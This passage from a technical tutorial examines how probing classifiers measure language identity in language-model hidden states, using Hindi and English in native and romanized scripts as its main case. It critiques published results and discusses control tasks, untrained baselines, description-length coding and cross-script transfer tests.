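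Real hidden states may not be in general position, and *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that there are then fewer achievable divisions. In the extreme case, the vectors are identical and no probe can divide them. More often, hidden states lie close to a lower-dimensional surface but not exactly on it. A probe can then use the small irregularities to fit random labels, but only with very large weights, which regularization discourages. Researchers therefore use control tasks to measure how much a regularized probe memorizes, while the main result depends only on accuracy on held-out texts.

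### A confidence interval for 200 test texts

Suppose that a probe labels 196 of 200 test texts correctly, or 98%. The textbook interval, 0.98 ± 1.96 × √(0.98 × 0.02 / 200), runs from 96.1% to 99.9%. It is unreliable near 100%, however, and if the probe got all 200 right it would run from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

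With *p̂* = 0.98, *n* = 200 and *z* = 1.96, the interval is (0.9896 ± 0.0217) / 1.0192, or 95.0% to 99.2%. A perfect score gives 98.1% to 100%. A probe that errs on 1.5% of all texts would still classify all 200 correctly about one time in twenty. With all 2,024 FLORES test texts, a score of 98% has an interval from 97.3% to 98.5%.

These calculations treat the texts as independent. If the 200 texts are 100 sentences in two languages, they may not be independent, because the probe can misclassify both versions of the same sentence, such as a three-word sentence made up mostly of names. The interval can instead be computed by drawing 100 sentences at random with replacement, keeping both versions of each, and computing the accuracy. After this is repeated a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the accuracies is the interval.

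Separate intervals are the wrong tool for comparing neighboring points on a layer-by-layer curve, because all the probes are tested on the same texts. The comparison depends on the texts where two probes disagree. Suppose one layer's probe gets 196 texts right and another's gets 192. If the better probe is right on five of the texts where they disagree and the other is right on one, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time, so the difference is no reason to think that the layers differ. Neither kind of interval covers other sources of text. A probe could score 98% on FLORES and much lower on text messages.

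### Kim and Lee's jump after the first layer

Kim and Lee carried out the largest layer-by-layer study discussed here, with 268 layers by their count. They used three multilingual models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, and three mathematics models, OpenMath2-8B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OpenR1-7B. They took 5,000 training and 2,500 validation sentences in each of five languages, not including Hindi, from XNLI, a multilingual benchmark for reasoning about sentences. For each layer, they trained a linear probe and a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) on the hidden state at the last position, after layer normalization, for at most three passes through the data. A linear probe has little chance of fitting arbitrary labels to 25,000 training sentences, and the reported accuracies come from the validation sentences.

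The paper reports as its main finding that accuracy rises by 76.4 percentage points from layer 0 to layer 1, and suggests that the first layer quickly reorganizes its input by language. The layer-0 scores for the individual languages suggest a less interesting explanation.

| Accuracy at layer 0 (%) | English | Spanish | Chinese | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
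| OpenMath2-8B | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 | 16.7 | 2.4 | 32.0 | 0.0 |

If the last token was the same in every sentence, all the layer-0 vectors were identical, so each probe had to predict the same language for every sentence. A probe that always predicts French scores 100% on French and 0% on the other languages. Kim and Lee report 2,680 training runs, or five for each layer and type of probe. Averaged over five runs, each language's score would be a multiple of 20, and the five scores would add up to 100. Both rows for the Llama family fit this pattern (OpenMath2 is a version of Llama). For Llama, each of the five runs would have had to predict a different language, which is possible but somewhat unlikely if the choices were random. The Qwen scores fit the pattern less closely.

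The shared token can't be ordinary punctuation. Chinese sentences usually end with 。 and the other languages use a different full stop, so a layer-0 probe given the punctuation would have identified Chinese easily, but it scored 0% or 2.4% on Chinese in two of these models. The shared token is more likely to be a padding token, which programs add to shorter texts so that they can process several texts at once. This is an inference from the scores, and someone should check it against Kim and Lee's public code.

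If this explanation is correct, the jump in accuracy measures how quickly attention carries information to a position that starts with no information about the rest of the sentence. One layer of attention can produce roughly an average of the sentence's token vectors, which is enough for a probe that recognizes common words. A simple test would be to average the token vectors at layer 0 and train the same probe on the result. If the probe identifies the languages well, the information was already present before the first layer, and the jump came from the choice of position.

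The study's overall average of 99.8% should also be treated with caution, because it is well above 93.2%, the mean of the six models' averages. Including layer 0 would lower the models' averages a little, but it can't account for GPT-OSS-20B, whose probe scored only 88.4% even in the last layer. The 99.8% does match Llama's accuracy in its first and last layers. *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2026), a later version of the work, gives the jump as 73.5 to 80.7 points, depending on the model. Its abstract omits both the 99.8% average and the earlier abstract's claim that the models distinguish languages by something other than script.

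### Is it more than surface script?

A probe that detected only the script could identify Chinese but would have to choose at random among the four languages in Latin letters, so it would score about 40%. Kim and Lee's probes scored far higher, which supports their original claim over the explanation that the probes detected only script.

Chinese had the lowest average accuracy of the five languages in four of the six models, even though a program that looks for Chinese characters would identify nearly every Chinese sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy on Chinese fell from 96.9% after the first layer to 59.2% in the last. This is also evidence against the probe simply relying on script. But the probe may have missed the easiest distinction in the data because of the position the hidden states were taken from or because its training was short, and either problem would make its other scores harder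 to interpret too.

Surface cues also include words such as *the*, *der* and *les* and letter sequences such as *sch* and *ción*, either of which are enough to identify the language of most sentences. Benton and colleagues' letter-sequence classifiers distinguished 20 romanized Indian languages with over 90% accuracy, so four well-known European languages should be easy to tell apart. Kim and Lee did not compare their probes with a classifier of this kind, so their accuracies can't show that the models add anything to what the spelling provides.

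Kim and Lee looked for evidence against surface cues in the model's vocabulary. A trained probe has a weight vector for each language, and the model has an output vector for each token. They assigned each token to the language whose weight vector was closest in direction to the token's output vector. For each language, they then took the layer where it had the most tokens and measured what share of those tokens actually belonged to it. The share was between 52.6% and 70.2% for English but never above 2.0% for Spanish, French or German. They interpreted the low values as a sign that the probes had found something more abstract than word identity.

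The check recognized Spanish, French and German tokens by their accented characters. The Spanish word *libro*, the French *livre* and the German *Buch* (all meaning "book") have none, so the check would count them as errors even when the assignment was right. This made low scores for these languages almost guaranteed.

The corresponding result for Chinese also doesn't account for the proportion of Chinese tokens in each model's vocabulary. The share was 16.4% in models trained on a lot of Chinese and 3.9% in models trained mainly on English, a difference Kim and Lee attribute to the training data's effect on the models' internal geometry. But if tokens were assigned to languages at random, the share for Chinese would equal the proportion of Chinese tokens in the vocabulary, which tends to be higher in models built for Chinese. The comparison means little unless that baseline is subtracted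 from each share.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

Kim and Lee's MLP could combine coordinates in ways that a linear probe can't, but it hardly did better. Their scores differed by at most half a point in five of the models, and the MLP did slightly worse in some of those. GPT-OSS-20B was the exception, with a gain of 4.5 points overall and 8.5 points for Chinese. The small differences are evidence that a linear probe can find most of the available information, although a more flexible probe has little room to improve where the linear one is already close to 100%. They don't show whether that information is about script or language, since both could be linearly accessible.

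The choice between a linear probe and a small MLP could matter for the four kinds of text. Suppose a model has one coordinate that is 1 for Devanagari and −1 for Latin letters, and another that is 1 when the text uses its language's normal script and −1 when it doesn't. Ordinary Hindi is then at (1, 1), ordinary English at (−1, 1), romanized Hindi at (−1, −1) and English in Devanagari at (1, −1). The two coordinates together determine the language, but the two kinds of Hindi are at opposite corners of a square, so no linear probe can separate the two languages. A linear probe would classify at most three of the four kinds correctly, while a small MLP trained on all four would classify them all correctly.

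A linear probe's failure on romanized Hindi doesn't prove that the hidden states lack the language information. An MLP probe can learn to derive the language from spelling patterns in the hidden states, so its success may reflect its own computation more than the model's. Linear probes are the better default because they are less able to do this, and an MLP is worth adding as a check when they fail.

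### Nearest neighbors

Lopo and colleagues compared linear probes with a method that learns no weights. They stored the averaged hidden states of 200 FLORES sentences in each of 204 languages. To classify a new sentence, they found the 256 stored vectors closest to its own and chose the most common language among them. Besides LaBSE, they tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary language model of similar size.

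| F1 on FLORES-200 (%) | Qwen, linear | Qwen, neighbors | LaBSE, linear | LaBSE, neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 94.2 | 83.7 | 95.1 | 88.4 |
| Middle layer | 91.8 | 55.3 | 94.2 | 78.9 |
| Last layer | 92.5 | 71.7 | 70.9 | 3.9 |

In Qwen's middle layer, the linear probe lost 2.4 points compared with the first layer, while the nearest-neighbor method lost 28.4. The same vectors can produce both results. Suppose that Hindi and English differ by 2 along one coordinate, and that in the remaining coordinates sentences on similar topics differ by 3 and sentences on unrelated topics differ by 10. The Hindi sentence about the good book is then 10 away from a Hindi sentence about cricket but only √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 away from an English sentence about another book, so its nearest neighbors share its topic rather than its language. A linear probe can put all its weight on the coordinate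 that separates the languages and classify every sentence correctly.

Lopo and colleagues connect the dip to the similarity of translations. In Qwen, the average cosine similarity between a sentence and its translations (1 means that the vectors point the same way) was 0.59 in the first layer, 0.92 in the middle and 0.37 in the last, so the nearest-neighbor score was lowest where translations were most alike. LaBSE fits this explanation less well. Its similarity was almost the same in the middle and last layers, at 0.76 and 0.75, yet its nearest-neighbor score fell from 78.9% to 3.9%. Average similarity is hard to interpret by itself, since it can be high simply because all sentences, related or not, have similar vectors. The linear probe still reached 70.9% in LaBSE's last layer, so training that pulls translations together had made the differences between languages small without removing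 them.

Lopo and colleagues warn that linear probes may conceal how much the language signal weakens between layers, but their own nearest-neighbor scores may exaggerate the weakening. They stored only 200 sentences per language, so at least 56 of the 256 votes always came from other languages, and using fewer neighbors might have worked better. They also didn't rescale the coordinates before measuring distance, so a few with large values could have dominated the result. Other ways of assigning a language to a hidden state also make assumptions. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) fits one bell-shaped cluster per language to the hidden states of each layer, and compares the result with methods that infer the language from the words the model would predict. Such methods can give different answers for the same prompt and layer.

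## Checking that the accuracy is not the probe's own doing

A linear probe and a nearest-neighbor method can score very differently on the same hidden states, so a score reflects the classifier as well as the model. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared them instead to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on the material.

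### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label the part of speech of English words, using hidden states from ELMo, an older language model with two contextual layers. To find out how much a probe could memorize, they also gave each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. If *book* got the adverb tag, every occurrence of *book* was labeled an adverb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

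| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags but 21.6 points better on random ones. It could learn almost any labeling of words, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, is the usual way to limit a probe, but it hardly improved selectivity.

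*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting probing results with control tasks, which it describes as assigning random labels to inputs. This doesn't work when each input is a whole sentence. A probe can fit random labels on its training texts, but it will be right only about half the time on new texts, however flexible it is. Selectivity is then the probe's accuracy on the real task minus about 50 percentage points, so it adds no information. Belinkov also notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks to properties of sentences.

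The random labels have to belong to something that occurs in both the training and the test data, such as a word. For Hindi and English, the researcher can probe one word at a time and toss a coin to label each distinct word. किताब and *very* might be labelled "English", and है and *book* "Hindi". Each word keeps its label in every sentence. In an invented example, the test sentences contain 10,000 words, of which 9,000 also occur in the training sentences and 1,000 are new.

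| Classifier | Language | Random labels | Selectivity | Language, new words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of training words | 95% | 95% | 0 | 50% |
| Linear probe | 99% | 70% | 29 | 98% |
| MLP probe | 99% | 92% | 7 | 98% |

The lookup table gets all 9,000 familiar words right and guesses on the other 1,000, which gives 9,500 correct answers on either task. Memorization alone can reach 95% on language because in native script a word's language, like its random label, almost never depends on the sentence. The MLP's low selectivity means its score on familiar words proves little. The MLP's 98% on new words is better evidence, since it could not have memorized them.

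Words that are missing from the probe's training data can still consist of tokens that appear in it. If the tokenizer splits Hindi almost into single characters, as GPT-4's does, a probe that memorized a few dozen tokens could label nearly every new Hindi word correctly. In that case, the researcher should also assign the random labels to tokens and check accuracy on tokens that are missing from the training data.

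High selectivity doesn't favor the language explanation over the script explanation, because the control task tests for memorization and detecting a script requires hardly any. A probe that detects only Devanagari would label every native-script word correctly and perform at chance on the random labels, so its selectivity would be about 50 points, the highest possible.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to penalizing memorization because people also learn words partly by memorizing them. Language identification also requires memorization, since nobody could work out that *book* is English without having seen it or similar words. But the control task concerns what the probe memorized from its own labeled examples, and a researcher studying the model has good reason to minimize that.

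### Selectivity also depends on the hidden states

Using a control task assumes that accuracy on random labels measures the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They used two ordinary probes and a prompting method, which trains a sequence of vectors to put before the input and then has the otherwise unchanged model predict the label.

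| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| MLP probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Accuracy on random tags fell by 13 points for the linear probe and 24 for the MLP when the hidden states came from an untrained copy of GPT-2 instead of the trained model, with nothing else changed. A probe can memorize a word's tag only if it can recognize the word, and recognizing words was easier with the trained model. Prompting had the lowest selectivity on trained GPT-2, but on the untrained copy its accuracy on real tags was barely above the 12.6% it would get by always choosing the most common one. The comparison is less clean for prompting because the network is also part of the classifier, so random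 weights damage both the hidden states and the classifier. The drops for the linear probe and the MLP are enough to establish the objection.

Selectivity is a poor way to compare layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspect that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. In large language models, token identity tends to be hardest to recover around the middle of the network, so the selectivity of a Hindi-English probe could peak there even if the language signal were equally strong in every layer. Selectivity is more useful for choosing between two probes on the same layer.

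### Can a hidden state contain more than the text?

Pimentel and colleagues also raise a more basic problem. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In a balanced set of Hindi and English texts, the label of an unseen text is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is one bit. Reading a native-script text removes the uncertainty completely, as the Unicode rule shows, so the text carries one bit of information about its language. The hidden state *h* is the output of a fixed calculation on the text, and therefore

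$$I(\text{language}; h) \le I(\text{language}; \text{text})$$

This is the data-processing inequality, which is also why later layers can't contain more information about the input than earlier ones. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the two sides are in fact equal. If no two inputs produce exactly the same hidden states, the text can in principle be reconstructed from them, so no information is lost. This argument doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to a model with random weights. They conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the model. They recommend using the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of the true information.

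Their own measurements show that real probes behave differently. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, on part-of-speech labeling in 11 languages. BERT's hidden states can't, in theory, contain less information than the word vectors, but the estimate for BERT was lower in six languages because the information was harder to extract from BERT with a probe trained on a limited number of examples.

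The usual reply is that ease of extraction is what matters inside the model. An encrypted Hindi sentence contains the same information as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Similarly, a transformer layer can do only a limited amount of computation on the hidden states it receives. After rescaling them, it begins by taking weighted sums of their coordinates, as a linear probe does. The next layer can therefore extract anything a linear probe can almost immediately, though only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

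*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes this reply precise by defining information relative to an observer who learns from a limited amount of data. Under this definition, the inequality need not hold, so processing a text can increase the information the observer gets from it. Pimentel and colleagues themselves had urged researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously.

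To find out whether the model made the language more accessible, a researcher needs to know how accessible it was beforehand.

### Baselines without context or training

A bag-of-tokens classifier counts how often each token occurs in a text and learns one weight per token. It uses the model's tokenizer but none of its layers. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* warns that methods that identify the language from hidden states can confuse it with script, tokenization or subject matter. This baseline measures how accurately token counts alone identify the language. It should score close to 100% on native-script Hindi and English, which share almost no tokens.

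A probe on the averaged embeddings can use what the model learned about individual tokens, but not their context. It can do better than the bag of tokens on tokens missing from the probe's training data, if the model's training gave them vectors similar to those of tokens the probe has seen. The choice between these two baselines can change the conclusion. Pimentel and colleagues had fewer than 3,000 training words for Marathi parts of speech. On that task, BERT removed 23.2% more of the total uncertainty than word vectors learned from those examples alone, but only 4.4% more than pretrained fastText vectors.

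The remaining baseline is the same network with untrained weights. A probe on this network will probably separate native-script Hindi from English very well. Suppose every token has a random vector of length 1 with 2,048 coordinates, and the probe's weights are the vector for है minus the vector for *the*. If we average the token vectors in a ten-token Hindi sentence containing one है, that token contributes about 0.1 to the probe's output. The other nine together typically contribute only about 0.009, because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The probe can therefore recognize है even though its vector is random, and adding other frequent words to the weights would cover nearly every sentence. Random layers on top would mix these vectors but not necessarily hide the difference.

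Experiments on other properties show how much the untrained baseline can vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on a BERT model with random weights could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The paper describes a case as harder when the result is large compared with chance but not compared with a randomized network. Distinguishing Hindi from English in their native scripts is likely to be such a case.

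In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes on an untrained network scored almost as well on every property tested as probes on a network trained to generate molecules. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 for the untrained network and 0.586 for the trained one. Only the trained network could generate useful molecules, so the paper concludes that these probes were insensitive to what training had achieved. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found a clearer difference when it searched three language models for coordinates that detect particular features. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and untrained copies 0.60 to 0.68. The paper attributes the untrained copies' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random layers.

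At the other extreme, *Inside the Loop* (2026) studied transformers that follow a chain of links from one item to the next. Probes for the intermediate items stayed within 0.008 of chance on an untrained model. Finding those items requires combining several parts of the input in the right order, which random layers don't do. Identifying the language of native-script text requires only detecting a few tokens, so it is much closer to the molecule example.

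Researchers who use an untrained network have to decide whether to keep the trained embeddings. Hewitt and Liang kept them and randomized only the layers above. A linear probe on that network labeled parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's trained layers. Keeping the embeddings isolates what the trained layers add, whereas randomizing everything also removes what the model learned about single tokens. Either version needs several random initializations, because a single one may be unusually good or bad.

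| Possible result for Hindi and English | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Bag of tokens matches the trained layers | Vocabulary is enough to explain the score |
| Embeddings do much better than the bag on unseen tokens | Training has grouped tokens by language, script or both |
| Untrained network matches the trained one | The score is no evidence of anything the model learned |
| Trained layers do much better than every baseline | Training has made the language easier to read from context |
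| Trained layers do worse than the untrained network | Training has made the language harder to read |

Native-script text will rarely produce the fourth result, because the baselines leave almost no room for improvement. Loanwords such as *school* are more likely to. With equal numbers of romanized Hindi and English sentences, a probe on that token's embedding can score only 50%, so any improvement in later layers must come from the preceding words. An untrained network also mixes in those words to some extent, so the useful measure is how much more accurate the probe is on the trained network than on the untrained one.

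### When every layer scores 99%

The baselines and every layer of the trained model may all reach 99% accuracy, even if some layers separate Hindi and English much more widely than others. On 2,024 test texts, scores of 99.0% and 99.5% differ by only ten texts. Suppose that Hindi and English hidden states form two bell-shaped clusters along the probe's direction, with centers 10 standard deviations apart in one layer and 5 in another. A boundary halfway between the centers classifies almost 100% of texts correctly in the first layer and 99.4% in the second, so halving the separation lowers the accuracy by about half a point.

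Kim and Lee's near-perfect scores for Llama leave the same doubt about its layers. A harder task doesn't always solve the problem. Martins and Dunn's probes for 200 languages had room to score higher or lower, but their scores were still similar in every layer, with only a modest decline. They take this as evidence that the model encodes language throughout, and it may be, but scores this similar give little reason to prefer one layer over another.

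Giving the probe less input can reveal differences between layers. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) used the hidden state of one randomly chosen token per sentence, which may be a name or a comma. In models that process text from left to right, accuracy was relatively low in early layers and then rose. The paper also ran its probes on BLOOM-7B1, an open multilingual model, at several stages of its training. Testing partly trained versions in addition to the untrained baseline can show when in training a difference between layers appears.

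### Measuring the effort in bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. In their setup, Alice has the hidden states and their language labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, Alice needs −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits to send a label to which the probe gives probability *p*. She needs about 0.18 bits if the probe gives the correct label probability 0.88, 1 bit if it gives 0.5, and about 3.1 bits if it gives 0.12, so confident mistakes make the message much longer.

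Bob doesn't have the trained probe at the start, however. In the version called online coding, Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe, at 1 bit each. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With two languages, the total is

$$L = t_1 - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels } t_i + 1 \text{ to } t_{i+1} \mid \text{their hidden states})$$

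where *t<sub>i</sub>* is the number of labels sent after block *i*, *S* is the number of blocks, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability given by a probe trained on the first *t<sub>i</sub>* labels. The following example uses invented costs for 800 texts and two layers.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Layer A, bits | Layer B, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | nothing | 50 × 1 = 50 | 50 × 1 = 50 |
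| 51–100 | 50 texts | 50 × 0.20 = 10 | 50 × 0.90 = 45 |
| 101–200 | 100 texts | 100 × 0.10 = 10 | 100 × 0.60 = 60 |
| 201–400 | 200 texts | 200 × 0.05 = 10 | 200 × 0.25 = 50 |
| 401–800 | 400 texts | 400 × 0.05 = 20 | 400 × 0.05 = 20 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **225** |

Without a probe, encoding the labels would take 800 bits. By the last block, the probes for the two layers are equally accurate, so a researcher who tested only the final probes would see no difference. The code for layer B is more than twice as long as the code for layer A because layer B's probe needed several hundred texts to learn what layer A's probe learned from fifty. A learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training texts, shows this difference in learning speed less precisely.

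Voita and Titov found that code length distinguished cases better than accuracy did. On ELMo's word vectors, below the contextual layers, an MLP scored higher on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), which would make its selectivity negative. But the code length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. ELMo's first layer gave an accuracy of 97.8% and a code length of 192 kilobits, compared with 95.7% and 294 kilobits for a version whose contextual layers had random weights. Code length was also more stable. Changing the random seed could reverse which of ELMo's two layers had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter code length.

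A probe may need only a few examples to separate native-script Hindi from English, so the first blocks should be very small, perhaps 4, 8 and 16 texts. Each block should contain both languages, and the two versions of a sentence should stay together. The order of the texts affects the total, so averaging over several random orders is sensible.

A short code shows that some signal is easy to learn, and in native-script text that signal may well be the script. If the dataset has equal numbers of all four combinations of language and script, the two labels vary independently, and a researcher can compute a separate code length for each from the same hidden states. If the script labels take 60 bits to encode and the language labels take 300, both can be learned from that layer, but script is much easier to learn.

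## Testing the probe across scripts

Separate code lengths show how easily a probe learns language and script from the same layer, but not whether what it learns about Hindi in one script also applies in the other. To find out, a researcher trains the probe on one script and tests it on another.

### Two transfer experiments

Both experiments use the four kinds of text, with all versions of a sentence on the same side of the split. In the first, the researcher trains the probe on native-script Hindi and ordinary English and checks that it works on new texts of the same two kinds. The researcher then tests the probe on romanized Hindi and English in Devanagari, without changing its weights, constant or rescaling.

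The second experiment trains the probe on romanized Hindi and ordinary English, then tests it on Hindi and English both written in Devanagari. All the training texts are in Latin letters, so the probe can't use the script to tell the languages apart.

None of the studies discussed so far ran this pair of experiments on Hindi, so the numbers below are invented. They give the percentage of each kind of text that the probe labels Hindi.

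| What the probe detects | First experiment: romanized Hindi | First experiment: English in Devanagari | Second experiment: native-script Hindi | Second experiment: English in Devanagari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script only | 1 | 99 | 50 | 50 |
| Language in either script | 96 | 5 | 97 | 6 |
| Ordinary English or anything else | 97 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Words and spellings of the training script | 35 | 70 | 45 | 46 |

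If hidden states recorded only the script, the second probe would have nothing to learn and would perform at chance. In practice, it will do well on new romanized text by using spelling alone, so only its results on Devanagari text are informative. A researcher who tested only Hindi would mistake the 97% and 99% in the third row for successful transfer.

Percentages like these depend on the probe's constant *b* as well as its weights. The second probe was trained only on Latin letters, so its constant can't correct for any shift that Devanagari adds to the output for every text. If the output before the sigmoid averages 7 for native-script Hindi and 3 for English in Devanagari, the probe labels both as Hindi because both numbers are positive, even though its outputs clearly separate the two languages.

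A ranking score avoids this problem. The researcher pairs each Hindi text with an English one and counts how often the probe gives the Hindi text the higher output, with 50% expected by chance. Both texts should be of a kind the probe has not seen in training. In the first experiment, that means pairing romanized Hindi with English in Devanagari. Pairing romanized Hindi with ordinary English would be misleading, because unfamiliar tokens tend to produce outputs near the middle, while ordinary English produces clearly English ones. Even a probe on random token vectors could then rank romanized Hindi higher most of the time.

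### Why the first probe can fail when the language signal is there

The two experiments can disagree. Suppose that the first probe labels 8% of romanized Hindi and 90% of English in Devanagari as Hindi, which looks like the script explanation. The second probe labels 95% of native-script Hindi and 9% of English in Devanagari as Hindi, which looks like the language explanation. (These numbers are also invented.)

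A small change to the toy model produces exactly this disagreement. Let the script coordinate be 4 for Devanagari and 0 for Latin letters, and keep the language coordinate at 2 for Hindi and 0 for English. Native-script Hindi is then at (4, 2) and ordinary English at (0, 0). The boundary that stays as far as possible from both runs halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them:

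$$4 \cdot \text{script} + 2 \cdot \text{language} = 10$$

Romanized Hindi, at (0, 2), scores 4 and falls on the English side, while English in Devanagari, at (4, 0), scores 16 and falls on the Hindi side. The probe gets both wrong, although the second coordinate records the language of every text. In the second experiment, the training texts are at (0, 2) and (0, 0), so the boundary depends only on the second coordinate and the probe labels all four kinds of text correctly.

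More generally, if the scripts are *s* apart and the languages *l* apart, the first probe labels romanized Hindi correctly only when *l* is larger than *s*. So in this model, if the script signal is stronger, the probe mislabels romanized Hindi even when a language signal exists.

A language probe can use script even when the language coordinate alone is enough. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for the max-margin probe, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training texts. They assumed conditions that favor the probe, with separate coordinates for the property of interest and a second, correlated property, and with the first property alone sufficient to classify every training text. Even then, the probe always gives the second property some weight if that property also separates the texts nearest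 to the boundary.

The proof starts with a boundary that uses only the right property and tilts it slightly. This moves the nearest texts farther from the boundary, and the other texts are far enough away that the tilt doesn't reduce the margin. In the toy model, a boundary based on language alone is 1 away from each training text, while the tilted one is about 2.24 away. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same max-margin solution if trained long enough. The proof requires script to agree with language on the texts near the boundary, and native-script text easily meets this condition because the two agree on every text.

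### Training on all four kinds of text

The simplest remedy is to train the probe on equal numbers of all four kinds. The Hindi texts in the toy model then average (2, 2) and the English ones (2, 0), so the averages differ only in the language coordinate. Script no longer helps predict the label, so training no longer favors a probe that uses it.

However, this probe's training data includes romanized Hindi, so its success is no longer evidence of transfer. A model could have one coordinate that responds to native-script Hindi and an unrelated one that responds to romanized Hindi. A linear probe could put weight on both and classify all four kinds of text correctly, even though the model has no representation shared by the two forms of Hindi.

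### Comparing directions

To tell a shared signal from two unrelated ones, the researcher can measure the language difference separately in each script:

$$d_D = \mu_{HD} - \mu_{ED}, \qquad d_L = \mu_{HL} - \mu_{EL}$$

The cosine similarity of *d<sub>D</sub>* and *d<sub>L</sub>* is 1 in the toy model, because both are (0, 2). It is 0 in the model with two unrelated coordinates. Comparing differences of means is safer than comparing the weights of two probes, because probes with quite different weights can classify the same texts equally well.

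A real result will usually fall between 0 and 1, and two reference values help to interpret it. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, so 0.3 would be far above chance. The highest expected value is somewhat below 1, because each direction contains sampling error. Computing *d<sub>D</sub>* twice, from two halves of the texts, shows roughly how far below. If the two resulting directions have a cosine of only 0.8, then a cosine of 0.7 between the scripts is nearly as high as can be expected.

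The angle between the language and script effects determines how far the two signals can be separated. At 90 degrees, removing one leaves the other intact. If their cosine is 0.6, removing the script direction shrinks the language difference to √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 of its size, which a probe can probably still use. If the cosine is close to 1, hardly any language difference remains.

### Removing the script first

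A researcher can also remove the script direction from every hidden state and then train the language probe on native-script text. If *u* is the script direction scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

The outcome depends on where *u* comes from. Suppose the researcher trains a script probe on native-script Hindi and ordinary English because they are the easiest examples of the two scripts to find. The probe's direction in the toy model is (4, 2), for the same reason as before. Removing this direction moves native-script Hindi to (0, 0), where English is, so no probe can tell them apart. Romanized Hindi moves to (−0.8, 1.6) and English in Devanagari to (0.8, −1.6), so the first coordinate now depends on both language and script.

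Comparing native-script Hindi with romanized Hindi gives the direction (4, 0) instead. Removing this direction leaves both kinds of Hindi at (0, 2) and both kinds of English at (0, 0). A language probe trained on native-script text will then also classify romanized text correctly.

Kumar and colleagues found the same kind of damage in trained networks. They tested the removal method on synthetic data and on tasks such as judging the sentiment of tweets. As the property to be removed became more correlated with the main task, the method destroyed more of the information needed for that task, until the classifier did no better than chance. Native-script text is the worst case for this method because its script and language are perfectly correlated.

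Script information in a real model probably occupies more than one direction, so removing one may not be enough. But Kumar and colleagues proved that the hidden states normally shrink with each removal, and that enough rounds can reduce them to nothing. It makes sense to stop once a new script probe performs at chance on held-out text, and then to check that a probe can still separate romanized Hindi from English. If it can't, a failure to transfer isn't evidence about the original hidden states.

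### Why successful transfer is not proof of abstraction

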